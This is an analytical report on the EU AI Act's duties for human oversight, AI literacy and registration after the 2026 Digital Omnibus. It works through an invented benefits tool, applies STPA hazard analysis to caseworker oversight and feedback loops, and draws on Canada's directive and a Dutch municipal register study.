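# Human oversight, AI literacy and registration as parts of one safety control system

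## What the three duties require

Human oversight, AI literacy and registration are three duties that lawmakers place on organisations that build or use automated decision systems. Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring such a system and intervening when it errs or endangers someone. AI literacy is the skills and knowledge people need to use an AI system in an informed way and recognise its risks. Registration means entering the system in a register, an official and at least partly public list that holds set information about each system. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, contains the most detailed version of all three duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the literacy duty, reduced one part of the registration duty and postponed the oversight duty. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to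 the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a web edition of the text.

The three duties are in separate articles, and in a large organisation different people will usually handle them. As safety measures, they look more like parts of one arrangement. Someone has to notice a system's errors and be able to correct them. That person needs someone to report the problem to, and someone has to get the cause fixed. Whether the three duties together produce this chain depends partly on what the law requires, of whom, and from when.

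### A benefits tool as an example

An invented city uses an AI tool to handle applications for housing benefit. The tool reads each application and recommends that the city grant or refuse it. It makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and 50 of them are wrong. Twenty caseworkers make the decisions, so each handles 50 applications in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves nine minutes for each application. In the Act's terms, the company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the city is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority in its work. The caseworkers, to whom the city has assigned human oversight, are the overseers.

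An engineer would call this office a control loop, in which a controller acts on a process, receives feedback on the result and adjusts its next action. The caseworker is the controller, and the process is the turning of the tool's recommendations into decisions. She can accept a recommendation, override it by rejecting or replacing it, or escalate the case to someone with more time, knowledge or authority. She gets feedback later, if at all, when an applicant rings up or wins an appeal.

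How she handles a file depends on her process model, the controller's belief about the state and behaviour of what it controls. If she wrongly believes that the tool copes well with irregular incomes, she will accept refusals that she would otherwise have checked. Her daily experience does little to correct this belief, because only two or three recommendations among 50 files are wrong, and a caseworker who accepted every recommendation would be right 95 per cent of the time. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what it fails to flag.

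Safety engineers call an action unsafe when a hazard results because someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. In the office, a caseworker might confirm a wrong refusal, or leave it standing when a document in the file contradicts it. She might reverse it only after the applicant has lost the flat. Or the city might switch the tool off after a fault and leave it off for so long that the backlog does more damage than the fault did.

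If the caseworkers catch 30 of the day's 50 errors, the tool will still produce about 50 more tomorrow, because an override changes one decision, not the tool. Fixing the tool requires a second, slower loop, in which caseworkers report errors to the city's managers, the managers report them to the provider, and the provider sends back a corrected tool. The caseworkers' check is also only one of several layers of safeguards, each meant to catch what the previous one missed. The provider's testing comes before it, and appeals come after.

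The first loop can be arranged in two ways. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish without that person. In the example, no letter leaves the city until a caseworker has decided. With a human on the loop, the tool issues decisions by itself while a supervisor watches and can reverse a decision or stop the tool. The city would have a human on the loop if it replaced its caseworkers with one supervisor and a screen of daily totals. An in-the-loop check guarantees that someone handles every case, but not that they think about it, which matters when each case gets nine minutes.

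### Which systems the strict duties cover

The literacy duty applies to AI systems in general. Almost everything else described below applies only to high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest duties because of their use or their place in a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists these uses. They include access to essential public services, and the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, classes certain uses of this kind as high-risk. A tool that assesses who may receive housing benefit would very probably qualify.

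Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial consolidated text, sets out the current exemption from high-risk status. Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The provider can rely on any of four conditions: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or carries out a preparatory task. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

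The oversight duties depend on that judgement. They would not apply if the company could describe its benefits tool as only preparing cases for the caseworkers, even though caseworkers follow its recommendations most of the time. The profiling rule probably rules out that description for the city's tool, because the tool evaluates applicants' personal circumstances. The rule would not exclude a tool that only sorted incoming documents, although someone could still lose the benefit because of a misfiled pay slip.

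### Literacy under Article 4

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union replaced it in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know, the context of use, and the people on whom they will use the system. Under a new sentence, nobody has to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual.

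The recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, give two reasons: a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and it burdened smaller companies in particular. Public bodies take over some of the work. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

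The change turns the duty from achieving a result into making an effort. Under the old wording an inspector could at least ask whether the caseworkers knew enough, whereas now the inspector must ask whether the city did something suitable to help them learn. An hour of general e-learning counts as a measure, although the objection that it ignores the context, because it doesn't cover housing benefit, seems sound. But a caseworker's failure to recognise a wrong refusal after finishing the course does not prove a breach. The Act does not settle how far courses change what people do at work, which is a question for training studies.

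For overseers of high-risk systems, Article 26 separately sets a stricter competence requirement than Article 4, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. The sentence about guarantees limits only the obligation in Article 4.

### What the provider must build: Articles 13 and 14

Article 14, on human oversight, mainly imposes a design duty. In Osborne Clarke's text, the provider must develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The 50 wrong recommendations are an example of such a remaining risk. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

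Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. A caseworker who sees one file at a time can spot an odd recommendation, but she can't see that refusals have doubled since Tuesday. Someone needs to see the results across all files to notice that, so a provider that supplies only a single-file screen has arguably met only part of the requirement.

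Point (b) is to stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses, especially where a system makes recommendations for human decisions. The benefits tool is the typical case. This point requires only awareness, and the article contains no duty to measure or reduce how often caseworkers follow wrong recommendations.

Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "0.8" beside a name, the caseworker has to know whether the number is the probability that the applicant is eligible, a measure of similarity to earlier successful applications, or something else.

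Point (d) is the ability to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is the power of a human in the loop, although Article 14 does not use that phrase. Article 14 also does not specify how easy the override must be. If an interface lets a caseworker accept a refusal with one click but requires a page of reasons to override it, she is still free to decide, but writing the reasons uses up her nine minutes.

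Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This suits a human on the loop. For a machine, the safe state is often standstill, but a safe state is harder to define in a benefits office. Stopping the tool there leaves 1,000 people a day without an answer unless the city has kept the staff and procedures to decide by hand.

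All five points require the provider to enable the overseer to understand, notice or override, but they don't cover whether the overseer does so. A system could meet every point on paper and still send 50 errors a day through an office where nobody ever overrides it.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification by such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is an in-the-loop rule in the strict sense. The separation matters because a second person who merely countersigns adds little. Lawmakers may lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and these areas include many of the settings where one would expect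 such systems. Article 14(5) does not cover the benefits tool, so one caseworker per file is enough.

Article 13 covers the instructions for use, from which an overseer has to get much of their process model. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, its tested and expected level of accuracy, and the known circumstances that may reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, it must also state how the system performs for specific groups. The instructions must describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs. For the city, knowing where errors occur is more useful than knowing the average accuracy. A caseworker who knows only that the tool is right 95 per cent of the time has no reason to check one file more closely than another. If she also knows that 30 of the 50 daily errors concern self-employed applicants, she can spend her time on their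 files.

### What the deployer must do: Article 26

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, in this case the city. The city must use the tool according to its instructions. It must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Unlike Article 4, this sets a condition on the individual, so the city may not assign oversight to a caseworker who lacks the necessary competence, even if it has offered her training.

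Oversight can fail for lack of any one of the four requirements. A well-trained caseworker may lack authority because her team leader must sign every override. A caseworker with training and authority may lack support because a target of 50 files a day leaves no time to use either. The Act does not define the four requirements or set numbers for them. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so nine minutes per file is the city's choice. A regulator that thought this too short would have to argue that it fails the requirement of "support".

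The city must also monitor the tool and pass on information in the three situations set out in Article 26(5). In ordinary operation, the deployer informs the provider "where relevant", according to Osborne Clarke's text. If the city has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights under Article 79(1), it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on the market). If the city identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

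The Act's escalation path starts with the city, which the duties bind as an organisation. Article 26 does not describe how a caseworker's suspicion gets to the official who can suspend the tool, who that official is, or how soon the caseworker should hear back. The closest provision is Article 27, which requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The assessment must describe how the city will implement oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. A city that takes the assessment seriously would set out its internal escalation path there, but one that does not could write a single sentence under the heading.

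Article 26 also requires deployers to inform other people who might notice errors. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that it uses the system. An applicant who knows a tool was involved can at least ask about it.

### Who registers what: Articles 49 and 71 and Annex VIII

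The Commission runs an EU database, and Article 71 requires its public part to be user-friendly, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Annex VIII sets out the database's contents. What each organisation must enter depends on its role and the type of system.

| Who | What goes into the register | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an Annex III high-risk system | Provider, name of the system, intended purpose, short description of inputs and operating logic, status, any certificate, member states, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | The public |
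| Provider who judges an Annex III system not high-risk | Provider, name of the system, intended purpose, the condition in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies, status | The public |
| Public authority that uses an Annex III high-risk system | The authority, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its impact assessments | The public |
| Any of these, for biometrics, law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control within Article 49(4) | A reduced set, without the operating logic or the impact assessments | The Commission and designated national authorities |
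| Provider or public deployer of an Annex III system for critical infrastructure | An entry at national level | Depends on the national register |
| Private company that uses a high-risk system | Nothing | Nobody |

High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, are absent from the table because Article 49 covers only Annex III.

The benefits tool would have two entries. The company registers the tool before selling it, and the city registers its use before switching it on. An outsider could read the instructions for use in the company's entry, including the declared accuracy and the planned oversight measures. The city's entry would add a summary of its fundamental rights assessment. Neither entry has to state how many caseworkers oversee the tool, how often they override it or how often they are right. The public therefore has to guess how the planned oversight works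 in practice. Studies of existing registers offer some evidence on whether anybody looks at such entries.

The register directly affects operations in one case. Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. This makes registration a condition of use, though a crude one, because the entry only has to exist, whatever its quality.

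The 2026 amendments changed the second row of the table by deleting points 7 and 9 of Section B of Annex VIII. In the 2024 text, point 7 was a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considered the system not high-risk, and point 9 was a list of the member states in which the system was available. A provider who relies on Article 6(3) must still register. According to the recital, the deletion streamlines compliance, registration of these systems is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and the provider must still document its assessment, which national authorities can request.

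The savings look small for firms of any size, because a provider still has to write down its reasoning and the cut spares it only one short summary.

Outsiders lose more. A journalist or tenants' group can still see that a company claims its tool does only preparatory work, but can no longer read the company's reasons. The company's judgement on this point decides whether anyone has to oversee the tool. Article 49(4)(b), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, also still refers to point 9, which the amendment deleted.

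### Logs, monitoring, incidents and explanations

The remaining provisions concern feedback, and they decide whether the slower loop from the office to the provider can close.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks, support the provider's monitoring and let the deployer monitor operation. The Act sets a minimum list of log contents only for remote biometric identification, and that list includes the identity of the people who verified a result. For other systems, nothing expressly requires the log to show whether a caseworker accepted or overrode a recommendation. An override is arguably an event relevant to monitoring, but a provider could also argue that it need only log the tool's own outputs. Nobody could calculate from such a log how often caseworkers disagree with the tool. Provider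 and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, though an appeal over a refused benefit can take longer.

Article 72 obliges the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data, which may come from deployers, on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Under Article 9 the results feed back into the provider's risk management, which forms the return path of the slower loop. The supply of data is the weak point of this path, because the deployer's duty to inform the provider applies only "where relevant" and the city may never send its override records. The European Union also dropped the binding template for monitoring plans that the Commission was to adopt by February 2026. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

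Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of Union law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

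Most of the city's 50 daily errors would not trigger any of this. A wrongly refused application is bad for the applicant, but a single one will seldom amount to a serious incident. If the refusals fell mainly on one ethnic group, they could amount to one, because discrimination infringes fundamental rights. Someone would first have to compare the refusals to see the pattern.

An error does not by itself oblige the provider to repair the tool. Article 20 requires immediate corrective action when a system does not conform to the Act. If the provider declared an accuracy of 95 per cent, and that level is appropriate for the purpose, a tool that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases performs as declared. The errors can lawfully continue, and it falls to the caseworkers to catch them before they affect applicants.

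Under Article 86, a person subject to a decision based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, again except for critical infrastructure, can require the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider them adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These requests may be the best way to detect errors in the whole arrangement, since the applicant has better information about her own income than the tool or the caseworker has. But they help only those who ask, and the Act does not require the city to pass what it learns from them back to the caseworkers.

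### Dates, standards and penalties

Of the three duties, only literacy is clearly in force in October 2026. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, and its new wording since 27 July 2026. The European Union postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, Article 14 and Article 26. These sections will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

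Article 49 on registration is in a later section of Chapter III, and Articles 71, 72, 73 and 86 are in later chapters, so the postponement does not mention them. On a literal reading, they have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is also postponed. The sensible reading is that there are no systems for them to apply to before December 2027, although the text does not say this explicitly.

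A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest, but private deployers of unchanged systems have no final date. If the city bought its tool in 2026 and the company never changed the design significantly, the city could use it for almost four years before the Act required it to give the caseworkers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

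For regulated products, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the application of several requirements, including human oversight under Article 14, where sectoral law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery is now almost entirely outside the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

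The lawmakers justified the delay mainly by the lack of standards. A harmonised standard is a technical norm written at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows it, the system is presumed to conform to the law. In July 2026 the recitals described the standards for high-risk systems in general as late, along with the national authorities that are to supervise those systems. This matters more for oversight than for most requirements, because "effectively" in Article 14(1) has no agreed test until a standard sets one, and the provider of a benefits tool assesses its own conformity under Article 43, without an outside body. The amended Article 96 now also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, so deployers may learn what "necessary competence" means before they have to provide it.

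The duties carry different penalties. The Act sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the provisions listed in Article 99(4), which include Article 26 but not Article 4, the literacy duty. The penalty for breaching the literacy duty therefore generally depends on national law, which under Article 99(1) may provide for fines, warnings or non-monetary measures. However, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm, now has exclusive competence over certain systems, chiefly those built on a general-purpose model by the same provider and those that form part of very large online platforms. Under the new Article 75c, the Office can fine any infringement at the Article 99(4) rate, even one not on the list. If the company had built the benefits tool on its own general-purpose model, it could face such a fine for neglecting its staff's AI literacy.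 The city, which is only a deployer, would remain under national supervision for the same neglect.

### Canada's graded alternative

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 for federal departments and has since revised, grades the duties by impact level, whereas the EU draws a single line between high-risk systems and the rest. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result, which gives an impact level from I to IV based on how serious, lasting and reversible a decision's effects are. In the directive as first issued, a system at level I or II could decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a human had to make the final decision. Level I required no training, level II required documentation, level III required training courses, and level IV required recurring courses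 and a way to verify that staff had completed them. The higher levels also required departments to publish a plain-language description of how the system worked. A refusal of housing benefit might fall at level II or level III, and the difference would determine whether the city's caseworkers had to make the final decision. An advantage of this grading is that oversight, training and publication requirements rise together, so a department that must have a human make the decision must also give that person some training. It shares a weakness with Article 6(3), because the organisation that wants to use the system fills in the questionnaire that determines its own duties.

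## Hazard analysis: the duties as one control loop

Hazard analysis is the engineering practice of working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Analysts using many of the traditional methods look for parts that might fail. They would find little wrong with the benefits tool, which makes 50 wrong recommendations a day while performing exactly as its provider declared. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an accident model that covers such cases, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The accompanying method of analysis is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Because STAMP traces accidents to inadequate control, an analyst can use it to put oversight, literacy and registration into one diagram and check how they connect.

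### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, contrast their approach with older methods that divide a system into parts. In one, engineers estimate how likely each component is to fail and combine the estimates. In another, they set out a chain of events, such as moisture entering a tank, the metal corroding and the tank bursting, and put a barrier between one event and the next. Both methods work if the components operate independently and behave the same way together as they do alone, but software and people often meet neither condition.

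The Mars Polar Lander is one of their examples. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors on the legs detected the landing. The same sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it into the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, draws a lander crash of this kind as a control loop in which false feedback produced a false process model, and the controller then issued a command that would have been correct on the ground.

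STAMP therefore treats safety as enforcing constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and a benefits office must not refuse people who are eligible. An accident happens when the controllers responsible for a constraint do not enforce it, whether they are programs, caseworkers or public authorities. A broken part is one of several possible causes.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It cites an American model that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need when selecting patients for extra care. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions because of structural inequalities, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. The paper also counts symbolic compliance, or risk management carried out for its own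 sake, as a hazard. An annual literacy course that omits the tool's known errors would be an example.

In a smaller case in the handbook, contributed by Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight downward pitch of an aircraft as it comes to a stop, and without that cue the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to add the cue, rather than blame the pilots, train them or buy stronger pedals. Similarly, if a city's caseworkers accept wrong refusals and never find out which of their decisions were wrong, a training course may be the wrong remedy, though the city will probably think of it first.

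### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA has four steps. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent, models the control structure, finds the unsafe control actions, and builds scenarios that explain how those actions could occur.

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. In the benefits office, an eligible applicant might go without money, the city might pay someone who has no claim, or an applicant might be unable to get a wrong decision corrected. From the losses the analyst derives hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Three will do here:

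- H1: the office has refused an eligible applicant.
- H2: the office has granted benefit to someone who is not eligible.
- H3: an application has gone past its deadline without a decision.

H1 does not always end in a loss. An applicant with savings can wait for an appeal, but one who is behind with the rent may lose her flat. "The caseworker is careless" is not a hazard, because it is a cause within one component, and starting from it would settle blame before the analysis begins. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint. For H1, the office must not refuse an eligible applicant, and if it does, it must detect and reverse the refusal before the applicant is harmed.

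The control structure is a diagram of who controls what. Controllers with more authority are placed higher, commands run down and feedback runs up. Here, the decisions on applications are at the bottom. The caseworker is above them, the city's managers are above her, and the market surveillance authority is above both the city and the provider, which controls the tool's design. As Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, an AI system can be either a controller or part of the process under control. The benefits tool is part of the process as long as a caseworker decides every case. If the city let the tool issue decisions without a caseworker, the tool would become a controller, and whoever replaced the caseworkers would supervise it.

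The three duties belong in different places in this diagram. Literacy shapes the caseworker's process model and the rules by which she decides. Oversight supplies the control actions, giving her the ability and authority to override the tool, stop it or escalate. Registration is a feedback channel through which regulators and the public learn that the tool exists, who uses it and for what. It gives them no control over the tool, so for that they need other means, such as an inspection, a court case or a question in the city council. Logs, complaints and incident reports are also feedback, but about what the tool and the office actually do.

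Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the feedback to choose a safe action, or feedback that reaches someone with no power to act on it. They also warn that an arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the command or sends the report.

### Weak links on the way up

In the AI Act, the downward control actions, such as the power to override, are stronger than the upward feedback, which is weak at almost every level.

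The caseworker's process model starts with her training and the instructions for use, but only feedback can keep it accurate. No provision expressly requires the city to tell her when an appeal reverses one of her decisions. Higher in the control loop, the provider and the authority may hear little about ordinary wrong refusals because of gaps in the logging and reporting duties.

The register does little to fill the gap, because an entry includes the provider's declared accuracy but no performance data from the city. A regulator or journalist who read it would still have a process model of the office with no information about how the tool performs there.

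The law also leaves some controllers unnamed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found a comparable gap in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which reconstructs the control structure of a generic AI company from published safety frameworks and legislation. Four control actions had no named person or body to carry them out. These included incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a deployment, even though someone could widen one. Carlucci and colleagues stress that such people may exist inside the companies. Similarly, Article 26 does not identify the city official who can suspend the benefits tool. A well-run city will have appointed one anyway, but an outsider has no way to check.

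### Unsafe control actions in the benefits office

In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways an action can be unsafe: it is not given, it is given, it is given at the wrong time or it lasts for the wrong length of time. The analyst must state the context for each unsafe action, because an action that was unsafe in every context would not be in the design. The analyst then rewrites each unsafe action as a requirement that rules it out.

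| Controller and action | Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker: override | Not given | She does not override a refusal when the file shows that the applicant is eligible (H1) | She must override every refusal that the file contradicts |
| Caseworker: override | Given | She overrides a refusal when the file supports it (H2) | She must not override a refusal that the file supports |
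| Caseworker: override | Too late | She reverses a wrong refusal after the applicant's rent is due (H1) | She must reverse wrong refusals before the rent is due |
| Caseworker: escalate | Not given | She does not report an error that keeps recurring in her files (H1, H2) | She must report recurring errors to a named manager |
| Manager: suspend the tool | Not given | The manager leaves the tool running when wrong refusals have risen sharply (H1) | The manager must suspend the tool once wrong refusals pass a set level |
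| Manager: suspend the tool | Stopped too soon | The manager restarts the tool before anyone has tested the correction on the city's own cases (H1, H2) | The manager must keep the tool off until it passes such a test |
| Manager: suspend the tool | Kept up too long | The manager keeps the tool off after it has passed the test, while applications go past their deadline (H3) | The manager must restart the tool once it has passed |
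| Provider: correct the tool | Not given | The provider does not correct the tool when reports show that errors concentrate on self-employed applicants (H1) | The provider must correct such a pattern within a set time |
| Provider: correct the tool | Given | The provider releases a correction that causes new wrong refusals in another group (H1) | The provider must test each correction on all groups before release |

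The two requirements about whether to override are in tension. A city that praised its caseworkers for overriding often would meet one by breaching the other, so an override rate alone is weak evidence of whether oversight works.

Some requirements also depend on feedback that nobody collects. The manager must suspend the tool when wrong refusals pass a set level, and so needs to know how many there are. Counting overrides is not enough, because the count leaves out errors that the caseworkers missed. If they became less attentive, overrides would fall and the tool would seem to have improved. The city would need another source, for example a daily sample of files that a second caseworker decides without seeing the tool's recommendation. The AI Act does not require such a sample, but the decision to suspend the tool, one of the most important control actions in the office, depends on something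 like it.

Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but this claim does not cover the contexts, which the analyst has to think of. An analyst who did not know that self-employed applicants have irregular incomes would have left the row about them out of the table.

### Why a caseworker lets a wrong refusal stand

The table describes actual conditions, not what the caseworker believes. Her beliefs enter in the fourth step, which explains why an unsafe control action would occur. The handbook traces such an action to a breakdown of the controller, a poor decision rule, an unsafe instruction from another controller, or a process model that does not match reality.

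Suppose a caseworker leaves a wrong refusal standing. The income record on her screen may be two years old, or she may misread a similarity score of 0.2 as a 20 per cent chance that the applicant is eligible. She may trust the tool with irregular incomes because the appeals that would correct her take eight months, or because nobody tells her how they end. Her team leader may have to sign each override, so she requests them only for the most obvious cases. Or a manager may have told everyone to clear the backlog by Friday.

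In the handbook's method, the analyst also looks for scenarios in which the controller takes the right action but it has no effect. For example, the caseworker could override the refusal at 4 p.m., after the mail system sent the letter at noon.

Training under the literacy duty would address only some of the items on this list. A good course would teach her what the score means, and it might make her more wary of old records. It would not speed up the appeals, remove the signature rule, lift the Friday deadline or hold back the letter. Those changes are up to her managers and whoever designs the office's software. If the city responded to every item with more training, it would repeat the mistake of blaming the pilots for a problem with the pedals.

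Building scenarios is the least mechanical part of STPA. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for it, partly because new practitioners get stuck at this step and so that reviewers can find gaps in a set of scenarios.

Even from a complete set of scenarios, the city could not tell how often each one occurs. STPA is a worst-case method, and analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard against it already exists. Old income records might account for 30 of the 50 daily errors or for one a year. The analysis treats both possibilities alike, so the city can't use it to decide which problem to spend money on first. With STPA, analysts can rank scenarios only by the losses they lead to.

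The analysis also does not show that a fix works. The blind daily sample is a reasonable idea that follows from a requirement, but it is untested until somebody tries it and counts the errors before and after. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods had found and many more, at lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and a longer list of scenarios is not evidence of fewer accidents. The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and identify different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to make such judgements open to inspection.

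### Avola: a welfare tool and its register entry

In the TU Delft study *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a real counterpart of the invented benefits tool. They asked how much of a system's control structure people could reconstruct from a public register. They worked with a Dutch city under the pseudonym De Gemeente, whose register listed 18 algorithmic systems in use and two retired ones.

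The chosen tool is Avola, which the register classes as high risk. Caseworkers consult it when deciding whether someone is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a business rule engine, meaning it applies the conditions in the law as explicit rules, which legal experts have validated. The register described its datasets, its legal basis, the caseworker's final say, and the routes for complaints and freedom of information requests. It also recorded that the city had carried out two impact assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights.

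Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three in algorithm governance and one as the product owner responsible for Avola. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city. The other two came from civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The researchers interviewed the city staff, then drew a preliminary map of the system from the register and other documentation. The four participants from the ombudsman and civil society then discussed the register in a first workshop.

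Six of the eight then joined one of two three-hour mapping workshops, with two city employees in one and the four outsiders in the other. After a 20-minute introduction to STPA, the participants each worked alone for 40 minutes with a large printed map and a worksheet of 11 questions. They then spent another 40 minutes comparing and adding to their maps as a group. The researchers merged the six maps into one and carried out the full safety analysis themselves.

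The participants saw different gaps. The city staff added the political levels, starting with the aldermen, who receive the impact assessment results and use them to approve or reject a system. The civil society staff added complaint routes that the register did not mention, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the assessments, when, and whether the results still applied to the current version of Avola.

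The published excerpt of the analysis lists three losses: denial of benefits eligibility, deterioration of the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. Four loss scenarios connect them, and each starts where the previous safeguard has failed.

In scenario A, a check against government databases returns outdated information about a resident, and Avola produces a wrong result. The caseworker trusts the result, perhaps because a tool that "implements the law" seems immune to the biases of systems that learn from data. She approves it, and the resident wrongly loses a benefit. The register emphasised that the caseworker decides but, as one civil society participant pointed out, it could not show the conditions under which she does so. For instance, she might be short of time, and she would have to justify a decision against Avola in writing, which quality assurance staff would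 then check.

In scenario B the resident complains, and her complaint goes to the relevant department and then to the caseworker who handled the case. Avola also sends incident reports to its developer, but the participants could not tell whether these covered individual decisions or only technical faults. The city's fundamental rights assessment noted that nobody tracked error metrics. If staff never analyse complaints together, the resident may get her money, but nobody sees a pattern or requests a change, and the developer does not correct the rules.

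In Scenario C, the resident goes to the ombudsman, who asks how the city has translated the law into Avola's rules. The assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment but does not explain them, so the ombudsman may be unable to give the resident a proper answer.

In scenario D, civil society organisations or the ombudsman consider going to court and need evidence. The register's only information about the fundamental rights assessment (FRAIA) and the data protection assessment (DPIA) was "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes". The researchers got access to the FRAIA and found no evidence of rights violations in it. Whoever completed it had answered the question about the city's error metrics by writing that error "is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An outsider who obtained the document through a freedom of information request would still have no figure to take to court.

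The scenarios are hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues did not observe a wrongful refusal, and they acknowledge that the developer may test Avola rigorously even if the assessment doesn't show it. Their firmest findings come from the documents. The register did not disclose the results of the assessments, and the assessment contained no error rate. One of their interview questions quotes the assessment as stating that the city lacked "proper tools" for evaluating and auditing the algorithm, although the city went on to deploy it.

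De Troya and colleagues conclude that the scenarios would not have been evident from the register alone. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much the workshops contributed, because the researchers also had interviews and an internal document that the public could not see. The sample was also small and included no caseworker, applicant or developer, so the account of how caseworkers decide comes from people in other jobs.

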